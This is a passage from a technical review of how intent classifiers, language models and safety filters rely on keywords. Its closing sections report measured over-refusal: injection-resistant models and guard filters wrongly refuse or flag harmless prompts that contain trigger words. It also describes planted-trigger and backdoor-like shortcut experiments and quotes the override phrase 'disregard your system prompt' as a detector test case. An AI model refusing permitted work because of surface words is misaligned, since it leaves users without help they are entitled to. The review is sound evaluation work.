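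A language model can do some of the screening but shouldn't make the final decision. *UNMASK* tested several models on 1,350 sentence pairs from a collection whose labels people often disagree on. Qwen3-32B matched the majority of human readers 80.3% of the time and correctly rejected 84.1% of the wrong labels, so it accepted about one in six. Ordinary requests should be easier to label than these pairs, but the similar classes in a keyword test are the most likely to cause disagreement.

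If there are too many edited sentences for people to label, they can label a random sample to estimate the share whose original label is still correct. A sample of 400 estimates this share to within about 5 percentage points. The tester can then correct the average score but not the individual scores, because the sample doesn't identify which of the remaining sentences have wrong labels.

Suppose that readers label 1,000 edited sentences. All the figures here are invented, and the classifier's accuracy on the original requests is 90%.

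| Readers' verdict | Sentences | Classifier predicts the source class | Classifier predicts the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source class | 850 | 700 | 130 |
| Target class | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| Disputed or two intents | 60 | 30 | 25 |

If the tester scores every sentence with its original label, adversarial accuracy is 74% and the accuracy gap is 16 points. On the 850 sentences that kept their label, accuracy is 82.4%. If the classifier also got 90% of those sentences right before the edit, the gap is 7.6 points. More than half of the apparent loss then came from sentences whose original label was no longer clearly correct. Restricting the test to sentences that kept their label also lowers the target-hit rate, from 23.5% to 15.3%.

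Dropping the disputed sentences can make the test easier, just as discarding failed drafts can, and it may leave very few sentences for some pairs of similar classes. The tester should therefore set the required level of agreement before running any classifier, and report the number of sentences dropped for each pair.

The 90 sentences that readers assigned to the target class are worth keeping as a separate test, scored with their new label. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, in which an edit should not affect the prediction, from sensitivity tests, in which a minimal edit changes the true label. "Check my alarm for seven" is a good item for a sensitivity test. In the invented results, the classifier labels 80 of these 90 sentences (89%) correctly. Scoring them with the old label would have counted all 80 as failures.

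Contrast sets contain texts that were edited slightly by hand to change the correct answer. Gardner and others made them for ten language datasets in 2020, and models did much worse on the edited versions, according to Ho and colleagues' survey of reading comprehension. Gardner and colleagues suggest a possible cause in their later work on single-word correlations. Many of the verb and preposition pairs in the contrast set for the spaghetti task have a strong or nearly significant link to one answer in the training data, so a model that relies on this link will fail when the edit reverses the answer.

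A strict way to combine the two tests is to give a point only if the classifier correctly labels both an injected sentence and a label-changing one, such as the oven sentence and "Check my alarm for seven." The word counter fails on the oven sentence and the alarm-and-time rule fails on the other, so neither gets the point. The careful reader gets the point because it responds to "check" only when the user is asking the assistant to check an alarm.

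## How much accuracy do intent classifiers lose, and what does the loss show?

In the central study, an ordinarily trained RoBERTa-Base scores 13 to 22 percentage points lower on sentences edited by GPT-4o than on the original requests. Some of that loss probably comes from reliance on keywords, but the study has no control to show how much. Older tests of intent classifiers, mostly from 2019 to 2022, give some idea of how much other causes could contribute.

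### RoBERTa's scores on the edited sentences

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* gives these accuracies, in percent, for RoBERTa-Base without any special training:

| Training data | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sentences per intent | HWU64 | 75.56 | 62.36 | 13.20 |
| 5 sentences per intent | Banking77 | 74.04 | 53.82 | 20.22 |
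| 5 sentences per intent | CLINC150 | 87.99 | 71.70 | 16.29 |
| Full training set | Banking77 | 92.63 | 70.29 | 22.34 |

On Banking77, using the full training set raised clean accuracy by 18.6 points and adversarial accuracy by 16.5, so the gap between them grew slightly. Because clean accuracy was higher, the loss fell as a share of it, from 27% to 24%. By either measure, training on much more data changed the loss only a little.

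With only five training sentences per intent, some words become linked to intents by chance, but these links mostly disappear in a larger training set. If they had caused most of the loss, the gap should have shrunk a good deal with more data. The loss more likely comes from links between words and intents that run through the whole dataset, or from faults in the test set that more training data can't fix, such as sentences whose intent changed when words were replaced.

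The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for injection and replacement. If the Banking77 test set contained equal numbers of each, an adversarial accuracy of 70.29% could mean about 70% on both, or about 90% on injections and 51% on replacements. In the second case, injected keywords would have done almost no harm. The paper also gives no target-hit rate, so we can't tell whether the wrong predictions were the intents associated with the new words.

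It also does not give the number of edited sentences or the spread over training runs. If there were 1,000 edited sentences, sampling error alone would be about 3 points either way for the HWU64 score. Training adds more variation. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa-Base repeatedly on five sentences per intent and reported spreads of 1.7 to 5.6 points in accuracy, depending on the intents. Their classifier could also reject requests, which probably added to the variation. Noise of this kind could not explain a 20-point gap, but it could easily explain the 3-point difference between the gaps for HWU64 and CLINC150.

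The most serious omission is a neutral-word control. Without one, the gap measures the effect of everything GPT-4o did to the sentences.

### Separating keywords from other causes

At least four things could lower the score, and each needs a different comparison:

| Possible cause | How to isolate it |
|---|---|
| Reliance on keywords | Compare each keyword version with a neutral version that differs only in that word |
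| Changed labels | Have readers label the edited sentences, and score only those that kept their label |
| Unfamiliar phrasing by GPT-4o | Compare the original request with a GPT-4o paraphrase of about the same length that adds nothing |
| Longer sentences | Compare the original request with the same request plus a neutral clause written by a person |

For injection, the first comparison controls for both phrasing and length, since the two versions differ in only one word. The tester needs the last two comparisons only to learn why the neutral version is harder than the original.

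Replacement removes some keywords and adds others, so separating the two effects requires testing an extra sentence with the old keywords removed and no new ones added. In the invented alarm classifier, "Set an alarm for seven" puts set_alarm ahead by 1 point. "I need an alarm for seven to empty the oven" omits "set", and set_alarm and query_alarm tie. Changing "empty" to "check" then puts query_alarm ahead by 1.5 points. Without the middle sentence, a tester can't tell how much of the 2.5-point shift came from removing "set" and how much from adding "check".

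Suppose a tester makes two versions of each of 1,000 requests, one with an added clause containing keywords and one with an added neutral clause, and readers confirm that every version keeps its original label. A classifier labels 90% of the original requests correctly, 84% of the neutral versions and 70% of the keyword versions. Of the 20 points lost on the keyword versions, 6 come from adding any clause and 14 are specific to the keywords.

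The target-hit rate can strengthen or weaken this reading. Here are the predictions of two classifiers that both have these accuracies:

| Prediction | Neutral version (both classifiers) | Keyword version, classifier A | Keyword version, classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source class | 840 | 700 | 700 |
| Target class | 40 | 170 | 60 |
| Another class | 120 | 130 | 240 |

Classifier A's target-hit rate rises from 4% to 17%. It makes 140 more errors on the keyword versions and predicts the target class 130 more times, which is consistent with the keywords pulling predictions toward their own class. Classifier B's rate rises only from 4% to 6%. The keywords disrupt it just as much, but most of its additional errors are predictions of other classes, possibly because the words are rare in the training data or sound odd in the sentence.

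Classifier B could still be relying on keywords, because a word can be typical of several classes. "Check", for example, could suggest bank balances as well as alarms. The tester can look up whether the injected word is on the predicted class's keyword list.

The target-hit rate should also be measured on the neutral versions, since a classifier will sometimes confuse close classes whatever word is added. The 14-point loss is a net figure, so the keywords might, for example, have turned 170 correct predictions into errors and 30 errors into correct predictions. In that case, the margin of error on the loss would be about 2.6 points either way, if the requests are independent.

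The same comparison would help with ordinary requests. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya report that BERT often assigns "At the Charlotte airport, how many different types of aircraft are there for us?" to the airport intent instead of the aircraft intent. Replacing "At the Charlotte airport" with "In Charlotte" would show whether the mistake depends on the word "airport".

### How much do harmless changes cost?

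The 6 points for neutral words are invented, but real tests have measured something similar. In the paper *NATURE*, Alfonso-Hermelo, Rashid and colleagues (2021) made one change to each test request. They added fillers such as "actually", "like" and "if you can", replaced words with supposed synonyms or similar-sounding words, or used an existing tool to add or remove the final punctuation mark. Their stronger model, built on BERT, predicted both the intent and details such as dates and place names.

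These are some of its intent accuracies on the collection that HWU64 comes from:

| Change to the request | Intent accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 85.1 |
| Filler after the verb | 84.1 |
| Filler before the verb | 83.6 |
| Filler at the start | 80.8 |
| Filler at the end | 78.0 |
| Verb replaced | 74.2 |
| Adverb replaced | 65.6 |
| Final punctuation added or removed | 26.3 |

The fillers lowered accuracy by between 1 and 7 points. On ATIS and SNIPS, which have fewer intents, the drop was never more than 1.2 points. An older neural network without BERT lost 15 points when fillers were added to the end of requests in the HWU64 collection, so the drop also depends on the model. For a BERT-like classifier, meaningless extra words could plausibly explain a few points of the central study's 13-point gap on HWU64, but probably not most of it. The comparison is rough, because the central study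 used only five training sentences per intent and GPT-4o's clauses are longer than most fillers.

More worryingly, adding or removing a final full stop or question mark lowered intent accuracy by 59 points on HWU64, though it barely changed accuracy on ATIS and SNIPS. HWU64 requests such as "what alarms i have set" have no capital letters or final punctuation. GPT-4o usually writes both, and the central study's prompts don't tell it to keep the original formatting. RoBERTa's whole gap on HWU64 is 13 points, so it can't have been nearly this sensitive to whatever GPT-4o changed. Testers should still give the original and edited sentences the same formatting before comparing them.

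The figures for replaced words are harder to use because Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues chose the replacements with BERT, which predicts words that fit the sentence but don't necessarily mean the same thing. In "add tune to sxsw fresh playlist", the "synonym" for "add" was "play". SNIPS has separate intents for adding to playlists and playing music, so this was an accidental keyword replacement.

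They conclude from the large losses that models use particular adjectives and adverbs as clues. But when a request had no adverb, their program replaced a noun instead. Their example of an adverb edit changes "tune" to "prior". Most short requests contain no adverb, so much of the drop in accuracy to 65.6% may come from replacing nouns.

To check the labels, they had fourteen researchers in two groups judge 120 edited requests. The groups found the intent label reasonable for 89.0% and 85.9% of them, compared with about 97.5% of the unedited requests used as controls. A single small change had made roughly one label in ten doubtful. The central study prompted GPT-4o to make larger changes and, in replacement, to change the words that distinguish intents, so its share of doubtful labels could well be higher.

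Some losses in the paper are much larger, including a fall of about 40 points from adding fillers to the end of a request. For that figure, a request is correct only if the model gets the intent and every detail right. Average intent accuracy over the three datasets fell by 2.6 points, from 93.3% to 90.7%.

### Requests in other people's words

Unfamiliar phrasing is a separate problem from extra words. Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022) tested it without generating any text in *Benchmarking the Covariate Shift Robustness of Open-world Intent Classification Approaches*. They found intents that several datasets share, such as setting an alarm, then trained BERT on one dataset's requests and tested it on requests for the same intents from the others. This produced two test sets, one with 14 of CLINC150's intents and one with 12 based on HWU64.

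The classifiers also had to reject requests that fit none of the intents. With full training data, one of the best methods averaged an F1 score of 92.1 on the 14 CLINC150 intents when the wording came from the same dataset and 71.9 when it came from others. (F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses requests for an intent or assigns other requests to it.) On the HWU64 intents, the score fell from 92.4 to 84.3.

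With five training sentences per intent, the CLINC150 score fell by less, from 83.5 to 67.0, and the HWU64 score stayed at 73.1. Khosla and Gangadharaiah suggest that a model trained on few examples fits the exact wording of those examples less closely. In the central study, the Banking77 gap was also slightly smaller with five sentences per intent than with the full training set. Unfamiliar wording could therefore explain that difference as well as keywords could.

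Most of the loss on the CLINC150 intents seems to come from the option to reject. One trained model classified most of the reworded requests correctly when the test was repeated without that option and without any requests that belonged outside the 14 intents. It got 2 of the 30 requests about dates wrong, compared with 24 when it could reject them. The new wording had lowered the model's confidence below the threshold for accepting a request, but the correct intent still usually had the highest score.

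The central study's RoBERTa always has to choose an intent, so this second result is more relevant. It suggests that unfamiliar wording alone may reduce a classifier's accuracy only slightly. But the 14 intents are fairly different from each other, and the same loss of confidence could matter more among the 77 intents of Banking77, where the second-ranked intent often scores almost as high as the first.

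### Why some losses look enormous

*Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* (Einolghozati, Mohit and colleagues, 2019) reports that accuracy on requests about alarms and the weather falls from 87.1% to an average of 29.2% when the requests are paraphrased. The team produced most of the paraphrases by translating requests into Czech or Spanish and back, and the rest with a neural network that reproduces a sentence imperfectly.

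These two figures don't measure how much accuracy the classifier loses on paraphrases in general, because the team kept only paraphrases that changed its predicted intent. Even if the classifier had been right on 95% of all the paraphrases, every paraphrase in the test set would still have had a changed prediction. The team selected them this way to save human labelling time and make the test hard. A keyword tester should avoid this kind of selection when choosing among GPT-4o's drafts.

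Two people labelled each paraphrase afresh, with a third settling disagreements, and a prediction counted as correct only if the intent and all the details were right. By this standard, 29.2% of the predictions whose intent changed were correct, so the new intent was right in at least that share of cases. Einolghozati and colleagues say that the classifier rarely corrected an earlier mistake, so most of these paraphrases must have changed the meaning, although the translation systems that produced them were not meant to change the intent. For example, "Cancel the alarm" and "Pause the alarm" can look like paraphrases but belong to different intents. A tester who counted every changed prediction as an error would have greatly overstated this classifier's faults.

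The study also tested five versions of the classifier, trained separately and combined. They scored only 31.2% on the paraphrases, which the team had selected based on a single model's failures. The remaining errors are apparently not accidents of one training run, since five other models would probably have done much better if they were.

### Taking the keywords away

None of these tests targets keywords. The closest older test that does is a form of replacement in which people remove the keywords of the correct intent but don't add any from another. Larson, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Feature Mining for Constraint-Based Data Collection to Increase Data Diversity*, made such a test in four steps:

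1. Train a linear support vector machine on bags of words, the kind of word-counting classifier described earlier.
2. For each intent, take the words with the highest weights, leaving out rare ones, and put them on a "taboo" list.
3. Ask crowd workers to rephrase test requests without using the taboo words. A program blocks any answer that contains one.
4. Check by hand that the paraphrases are valid.

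They repeated this with lists of two, four and six words per intent. They also collected paraphrases for which no words were taboo. These show how much accuracy a classifier loses from rephrasing alone.

For CLINC150, the workers rephrased ten requests from each of 40 intents three times per round, making about 1,200 paraphrases. At five cents each, a round cost around $60. The team then tested a large BERT and FastText, a simpler classifier that averages the vectors of a text's words. Both had learned from the ordinary training data. The accuracies below, in percent, are for CLINC150 and the collection that HWU64 comes from:

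| Taboo words per intent | CLINC150, BERT | CLINC150, FastText | HWU64 collection, BERT | HWU64 collection, FastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 83.3 | 93.4 | 78.2 |
| 2 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 84.5 | 65.3 |
| 4 | 73.8 | 42.1 | 85.7 | 54.7 |
| 6 | 74.5 | 29.0 | 76.5 | 44.6 |

With six taboo words, BERT lost 19 points of accuracy on CLINC150 and FastText lost 54. BERT evidently handles synonyms well enough to classify most queries correctly without the usual words. But its loss is still about as large as RoBERTa's in the central study, even though the labels here were checked and the baseline already includes ordinary rephrasing. This is some of the best evidence that the central study's gaps are partly real.

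The accuracy loss varies a lot between datasets. BERT lost 3.7 points on SNIPS, whose seven intents differ widely, but 37.2 on ATIS, whose intents all concern air travel.

The loss could also come from odd wording or wrong labels. People who can't use the obvious words have to find less obvious ones. One worker turned "how much in taxes will i owe" into "how much do i owe uncle sam?", and another asked about "new shoes" for a car instead of tires. Larson and colleagues found that paraphrases sometimes became stranger as the taboo lists grew, and suggest that two taboo words may be enough. The paraphrases collected without taboo words can't correct for this strangeness. A few labels also look doubtful despite the check. For example, "This charge is a mistake" is labeled a fraud report, although a shop can charge someone twice by accident.

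A second experiment in the same paper shows how much this matters. The team collected new banking requests in three ways: ordinary paraphrases, paraphrases with taboo words, and paraphrases of unusual earlier requests that a program had picked out. The third method also produces varied wording, but without banning any particular word. Classifiers trained only on the ordinary paraphrases got these accuracies, in percent:

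| Test requests | Support vector machine | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paraphrases | 98.3 | 99.3 |
| Paraphrases of unusual requests | 77.4 | 83.2 |
| Paraphrases with taboo words | 58.9 | 83.6 |

The support vector machine was much less accurate on the taboo requests than on the unusual ones, but BERT was no less accurate on them. BERT's loss of about 16 points on the taboo requests could therefore come entirely from varied wording in general, and not from the absence of the taboo words.

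This comparison has two limitations. The unusual requests may also lack many of the common keywords, in which case they are not a clean control. The taboo words came from a support vector machine, so they are bound to lower that classifier's accuracy most, while BERT may depend on other words. Repeating the experiment with taboo words taken from BERT's attribution scores would show whether its keywords matter more than other changes in wording.

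### Unsupported requests that share the right words

Taboo words test whether a classifier can recognise an intent without its keywords. The reverse test uses requests that contain an intent's keywords but don't express that intent. Zhang and colleagues did this with real requests by removing some intents from the training data and checking whether the classifier rejected requests for those intents.

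They used two domains of CLINC150, banking and credit cards. From the 15 intents in each, they held out five that resembled some of the other ten. For example, they held out requests about when a bill is due but kept requests about how much it is. From Banking77 they held out 27 intents at random and kept 50. For comparison, they tested requests on unrelated subjects. The classifier rejected a request if its confidence in the most likely intent was below a threshold they had set on separate data.

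With five training sentences per intent in the banking domain, RoBERTa rejected 97.0% of the unrelated requests but only 78.4% of the unsupported banking ones. It classified 83.8% of supported requests correctly in both tests. On Banking77 with ten sentences per intent, the rejection rate was 94.0% for unrelated requests and 79.1% for unsupported banking ones. Accuracy on supported requests was also lower in the second test, at 59.7% compared with 70.3%, because a threshold strict enough to catch similar requests also rejects many valid ones.

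This fits the idea that shared words mislead classifiers. The most common word shared by requests for the two bill intents was "bill", followed by "pay", "need", "know" and "due". But the intents are also close in meaning, so a classifier that ignored individual words might confuse them too.

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. For the most confused pairs of intents, they hid the five most common shared words and ran the classifier again. It still confused most of the pairs. One request had evidently asked what day the user needed to pay a water bill. With the shared words hidden, little remained except "what day" and "my water", yet RoBERTa still predicted the bill-balance intent with 0.84 confidence.

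This is evidence against blaming everything on shared keywords, and it came from a RoBERTa trained on the full data rather than on a few examples. But the remaining words can still carry a lot of information. "Water" suggests a utility bill, and bill balance is one of the few intents that fit among the ten the classifier knew. Sentences with so many gaps are also unlike anything in the training data, and a classifier's confidence on such input means little.

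In another example, the user wanted to improve their credit score, an intent that shares keywords with asking for a credit score. With "credit" and "score" hidden, RoBERTa predicted a change of credit limit, with a confidence of 0.86. This was still wrong, but it was no longer the intent that shared those words. The two words may therefore have determined which mistake the classifier made, even if it would have made some mistake without them. Hiding five equally common words that the two intents do not share would test whether the choice of words matters, just as injecting a neutral word does in the injection test.

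## Do large language models and safety filters have the same weakness?

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* tested only RoBERTa-Base, which is very small by current standards. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, larger models also learned misleading links between words and labels. In the most similar recent test, GPT-5 was hard to mislead with vocabulary alone, unlike some small classifiers built on top of a large model. Safety filters are also text classifiers, and they still flag some harmless requests because of particular words.

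### Trigger words in the prompt

A large language model can classify text without training for the task. The user writes a prompt with a few labelled examples and a new text, and the model predicts the new text's label. Researchers call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so any link between a word and a label must come from the examples or from the model's earlier training.

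Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, tested whether models pick up misleading links from the examples:

1. Write a prompt with four labelled examples.
2. Choose a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut". Add it to the end of the examples that have one particular label.
3. Add the same trigger to test texts with a different label.
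4. Compare the model's accuracy on these texts with its accuracy when neither the prompt nor the texts contain the trigger.

They used two sets of film reviews, one of product reviews and one of social media posts that are either offensive or not. These are the averages over the four datasets for OPT, a family of open models:

| OPT model | Accuracy without trigger (%) | Points lost, word | Points lost, sentence |
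|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 84.1 | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7 | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8 | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| 13 billion | 90.0 | 18.9 | 32.9 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts. When the trigger was a word, the largest model lost about twice as much as any other, but when it was a sentence, size made little difference. They also found that the large version of GPT-2 lost 33.7 points on the reviews with the trigger word, while the base version lost 1.0. But the base version scored only 50% to 52% without any trigger, about the same as guessing, so its small loss is poor evidence of robustness.

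In one control, adding the trigger only to the prompt changed accuracy by less than 5 points in all but one case. In the other, adding it only to the test texts changed accuracy by less than 4 points. The large losses therefore came almost entirely from the link between the trigger and the label, rather than from the oddness of the added text. One example was enough to create this link, and in a prompt with eight examples, putting the trigger in one reduced accuracy more than putting it in four.

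In their survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) report that several other studies also found larger models more prone to shortcuts. This may be because larger models are better at learning new links between texts and labels from a prompt, whether or not those links are useful. With only four examples, a rule based on the trigger fits the prompt as well as a rule based on sentiment, just as position and shape both fitted the pictures of stars and moons.

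These experiments are closer to backdoors than to keyword tests because the researchers planted the misleading links. The experiments show that a model can learn such a link from a prompt, but they don't measure how often ordinary examples contain one.

### Reversing a planted link

Zhou and colleagues planted their links in training data instead, such as the one between "honestly" and high ratings, and reversed them in what they call an "anti-test" set. These are BERT's accuracies, averaged over five training runs:

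| Task | Planted text | Normal test set (%) | Reversed test set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp ratings | "honestly" | 63.4 | 36.4 |
| Yelp ratings | one of 15 similar expressions | 63.5 | 44.8 |
| Four emotions | "honestly" | 91.4 | 20.3 |
| Four emotions | one of 15 similar expressions | 91.0 | 50.2 |
| Feel of a beer in the mouth | a review of the beer's smell | 91.2 | 69.5 |

On the reversed emotion test, BERT scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. But the differences between the two columns overstate how much a misleading word lowers accuracy, because the planted text also raises BERT's accuracy on the normal test set. Accuracy on texts with nothing planted would be a fairer baseline.

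The beer test most resembles keyword injection. In training, each review of how a beer feels in the mouth came with a review of a beer's smell that had the same rating. In the reversed test set, good reviews of feel came with poor reviews of smell, and vice versa. The added smell reviews express real praise or criticism, but of the wrong thing, much as "check" in the oven sentence describes a real action that has nothing to do with alarms.

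Zhou and colleagues also tested Llama models with 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters. They found that larger models were not reliably more robust, and that smaller models trained to resist shortcuts sometimes did better than the Llama models. No model resisted every kind of shortcut.

### Newer models

Apparently no one has published a test of large language models from 2025 or 2026 on intent requests injected with keywords from class lists. The closest test is in *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (Chen, Yang and Hayou, 2026). Its classifiers sort prompts into mathematics, code and general text, which a company might do to send each prompt to a specialised model.

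Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o disguise 500 mathematics problems as coding tasks at three levels. The first changes the vocabulary, the second the structure, and the third the genre, by presenting the problem as a bug report. The correct label is always mathematics. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Classifier | Vocabulary | Structure | Genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, asked directly | 98 | 98 | 64 |
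| GPT-5-Nano, asked directly | 93 | 64 | 34 |
| Small trained network on Qwen3-32B | 11.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| NormStat on Qwen3-32B | 92.3 | 80.7 | 0 |

The last two classifiers use the vectors that Qwen3-32B, an open language model, computes while processing the prompt. This takes less computation than having the model generate an answer. The trained network averages these vectors and learns from labelled examples to separate the classes. NormStat measures only the vectors' lengths and compares the result with typical values for each class. On the original problems, the trained network scored 86.9% and NormStat 97.9%.

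GPT-5's 98% suggests that coding vocabulary hardly affects it when the classes are this different. But using a large model doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, since the network on Qwen3-32B lost 75 points when the vocabulary changed. NormStat isn't dependable either, since its accuracy on the vocabulary version was only 36.1% with the smaller Qwen3-8B.

The bug reports are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues meant people to recognise them as mathematics, but a person could reasonably call some of them general text, so some of GPT-5's errors may not come from shortcuts. GPT-4o also changed many words at once, so an error can't be traced to a particular keyword. Mathematics and code are much easier to tell apart than many of the 77 intents in Banking77, so GPT-5 could still have trouble with similar intents.

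In the same paper, RoBERTa-Base was trained on data that included school mathematics problems. It then classified 100% of similar problems correctly, but only 42.3% of the competition problems, even before GPT-4o disguised them and with no misleading words added. Someone running a keyword test on unfamiliar text could easily mistake a loss like this for reliance on the injected words.

### What happens inside a model

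Eshuijs and colleagues used the actors' names they had planted in reviews to study how a word changes a prediction inside GPT-2. The name linked with negative reviews lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 30 points, and the name linked with positive reviews lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 37 points, from 70% to 33%. When 1% of the training set contained a planted name, the model misclassified every review containing the name linked with the opposite sentiment.

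GPT-2 keeps a vector for each position in the text and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one position to another, and a feed-forward network processes each position on its own. The label comes from the vector at the last position.

To find the parts that carry a name's influence, the researchers used a method called path patching:

1. Run the model on a positive review that contains the "negative" name.
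2. Run it on the same review with a random name of the same length and gender, and save the output of every attention head and feed-forward network.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace the output of one part with its saved output from the second.
4. Measure how much this changes the difference between the scores for "positive" and "negative".

If replacing a part changes the difference a lot, that part carries much of the name's influence. On 200 reviews, one attention head near the end of the network had the largest effect, and two others had smaller ones. The main head gave more weight to the planted name than to random names. Tracing its input back showed that it depended mostly on feed-forward networks, especially the one in the first layer. The early layers apparently detect the name and add information about it at that position. The late heads then copy this information to the last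 position, where it pushes the prediction towards a label.

As a check, they transferred only this pathway from a run with the "negative" name to a run with a random name. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, compared with 63.5% when the "negative" name was in the text. The pathway therefore accounts for a little over half of the effect.

Switching off the late heads raised accuracy on positive reviews with the "negative" name by 18.5 points, to 81.4%. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than 1 point. Accuracy on negative reviews with the "positive" name also rose, but remained 11 points lower than with the original names. Later parts of a network can sometimes compensate for heads that are switched off, so this method may not work as well elsewhere.

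Eshuijs and colleagues describe the effect as a premature decision. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the information it stores at a name can't depend on anything later in the review, such as a remark that the reviewer fell asleep. But "decision" is a little strong, because the model classified 54% of the positive reviews correctly despite the wrong name. Other words can outweigh the name, just as they can outweigh the points that "check" adds in the invented alarm classifier.

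RoBERTa may work differently because it reads in both directions. The information it stores at "check" can therefore depend on the word "oven" later in the sentence. Models may also process ordinary keywords through different paths than planted names, which are the only shortcuts the study traced.

### Keywords in safety filters

A safety filter reads a request to a language model and labels it safe or harmful. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) looked for keywords in the training data of WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter filter. They ranked words by local mutual information, the frequency-weighted version of PMI.

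The five strongest signs of a safe request were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Words typical of harmful requests included "Write", "Create", "Generate" and even "the" and "of". None of these is alarming, but they became associated with safe or harmful requests because much of the training data is synthetic, with safe requests usually phrased as questions and harmful ones as commands.

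The researchers then made prompts by drawing between 1 and 100 words at random from the 100 most typical of harmful requests. These prompts are meaningless, so a filter has no good reason to reject them. WildGuard and another filter, NemoGuard, generally rejected more of them as the number of words grew. Both also generally rejected more of them than of prompts made of random words, which are a useful control because they are meaningless too. Still, a list of 100 unconnected words is so unlike a real request that this test can't show how often keywords cause mistakes in practice.

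Tasawong and colleagues also compared WildGuard's results on six sets of requests. Only 39.9% of the requests it flagged in ORBench were harmful, compared with 98.4% in XSTest. Words typical of harmful requests in the training data made up 29.8% of the words in ORBench's safe requests, but only 13.2% in XSTest's. This fits the keyword explanation, but keywords are probably only part of the reason for the difference. The percentage of flagged requests that are harmful also depends on how many harmful requests the test contains. And on WildGuard's own test set, 92.6% of flagged requests were harmful, even though 27.6% of the words in safe requests were typical of harmful ones.

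The researchers tried to correct for keywords without retraining the filter. They shuffled the words of each request, which removes most of the meaning but keeps the keywords, and subtracted part of the filter's output for the shuffled version from its output for the original. At full strength, the correction for harmful-sounding keywords raised the average share of flagged requests that were harmful from 69.2% to 75.0%, but it lowered the share of harmful requests the filter caught from 93.6% to 86.3%. Like "check", these words are useful evidence in many requests and misleading in others. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) instead changes the training by adding harmless requests that contain the harmful-sounding words.

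### Alarming words in harmless requests

*XSTest* (2023) is a set of prompts that tests whether language models refuse requests that only sound unsafe. Some of its safe prompts use a word that has a harmful meaning in other contexts, as in killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) or blowing up a balloon. Refusing these prompts is evidence of what the paper calls lexical overfitting, or giving too much weight to particular words.

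Researchers now also use XSTest to test safety filters. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its own filter, Arbiter, wrongly flagged 4.80% of the safe prompts.

NotInject does something similar for prompt injection, an attack in which text given to a language model tries to override its instructions. Despite the name, prompt injection has nothing to do with keyword injection. NotInject's prompts are all harmless, but each contains one, two or three words typical of such attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports these results for general safety filters:

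- LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own filter, and ShieldGemma flagged none of the prompts.
- WildGuard flagged 0.88% of the prompts with one trigger word and 2.65% of those with three.
- Qwen3Guard flagged none with one trigger word and 3.54% with three.
- Granite flagged 1.77% with one trigger word and 10.62% with three.

These percentages imply 113 prompts for each number of trigger words. Qwen3Guard's increase from zero prompts to four could be chance, but Granite's increase from two to twelve probably isn't. A filter with a perfect score here can still wrongly flag safe prompts in other tests. Tasawong and colleagues found that 22.1% of the XSTest prompts flagged by ShieldGemma were safe.

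Filters made specifically to detect prompt injection do much worse. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested five of them on 113 harmless prompts with three attack words each, and again after removing those words. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each one flagged:

| Filter | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with attack words | Same prompts, words removed |
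|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| FMOPS | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

Li and colleagues say that inserting a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%. The largest increase in the table, 49.4 points for LakeraGuard, comes from comparing two different sets of prompts, and each prompt in the second set has three trigger words. The last two columns are a much better comparison because they cover the same prompts with and without the trigger words. Removing the words lowered LakeraGuard's rate by only about 11 points, so most of its wrong flags had some other cause. ProtectAIv2's rate fell by 30 points. Deepset flagged nearly everything with or without the words.

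Some developers train the language model itself to resist prompt injection, which can make it refuse harmless text. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested two such methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on 61 harmless samples. A model trained with StruQ refused 70% to 71% of them, including documentation on how to "ignore whitespace differences" when comparing files. A model trained with SecAlign refused 3.3% to 6.7% of samples with trigger words in ordinary contexts and 45% to 65% of those with trigger words in text about security.

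Li and colleagues measured much lower refusal rates for the same two methods on their 113 prompts. With StruQ, Llama 3 refused 12.4% of them and Mistral, another open model, refused 15.0%. With SecAlign, Llama 3 refused 15.9% and Mistral refused none. The rate evidently depends heavily on the prompts and the model, so a single percentage is a poor summary of a method.

*PIDS-Bench* (2026) examined a simple detector that adds up weights for words, like the invented alarm classifier, so the effect of each word is visible. The words that counted towards an attack included "disregard", "instructions", "system" and "hidden". The detector gave an attack probability of 0.717 to a question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky, and 0.850 to a request for help with making a system prompt more secure. Two neural detectors in the study also flagged harmless text about security,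 though possibly for different reasons.

### How these tests differ from intent tests

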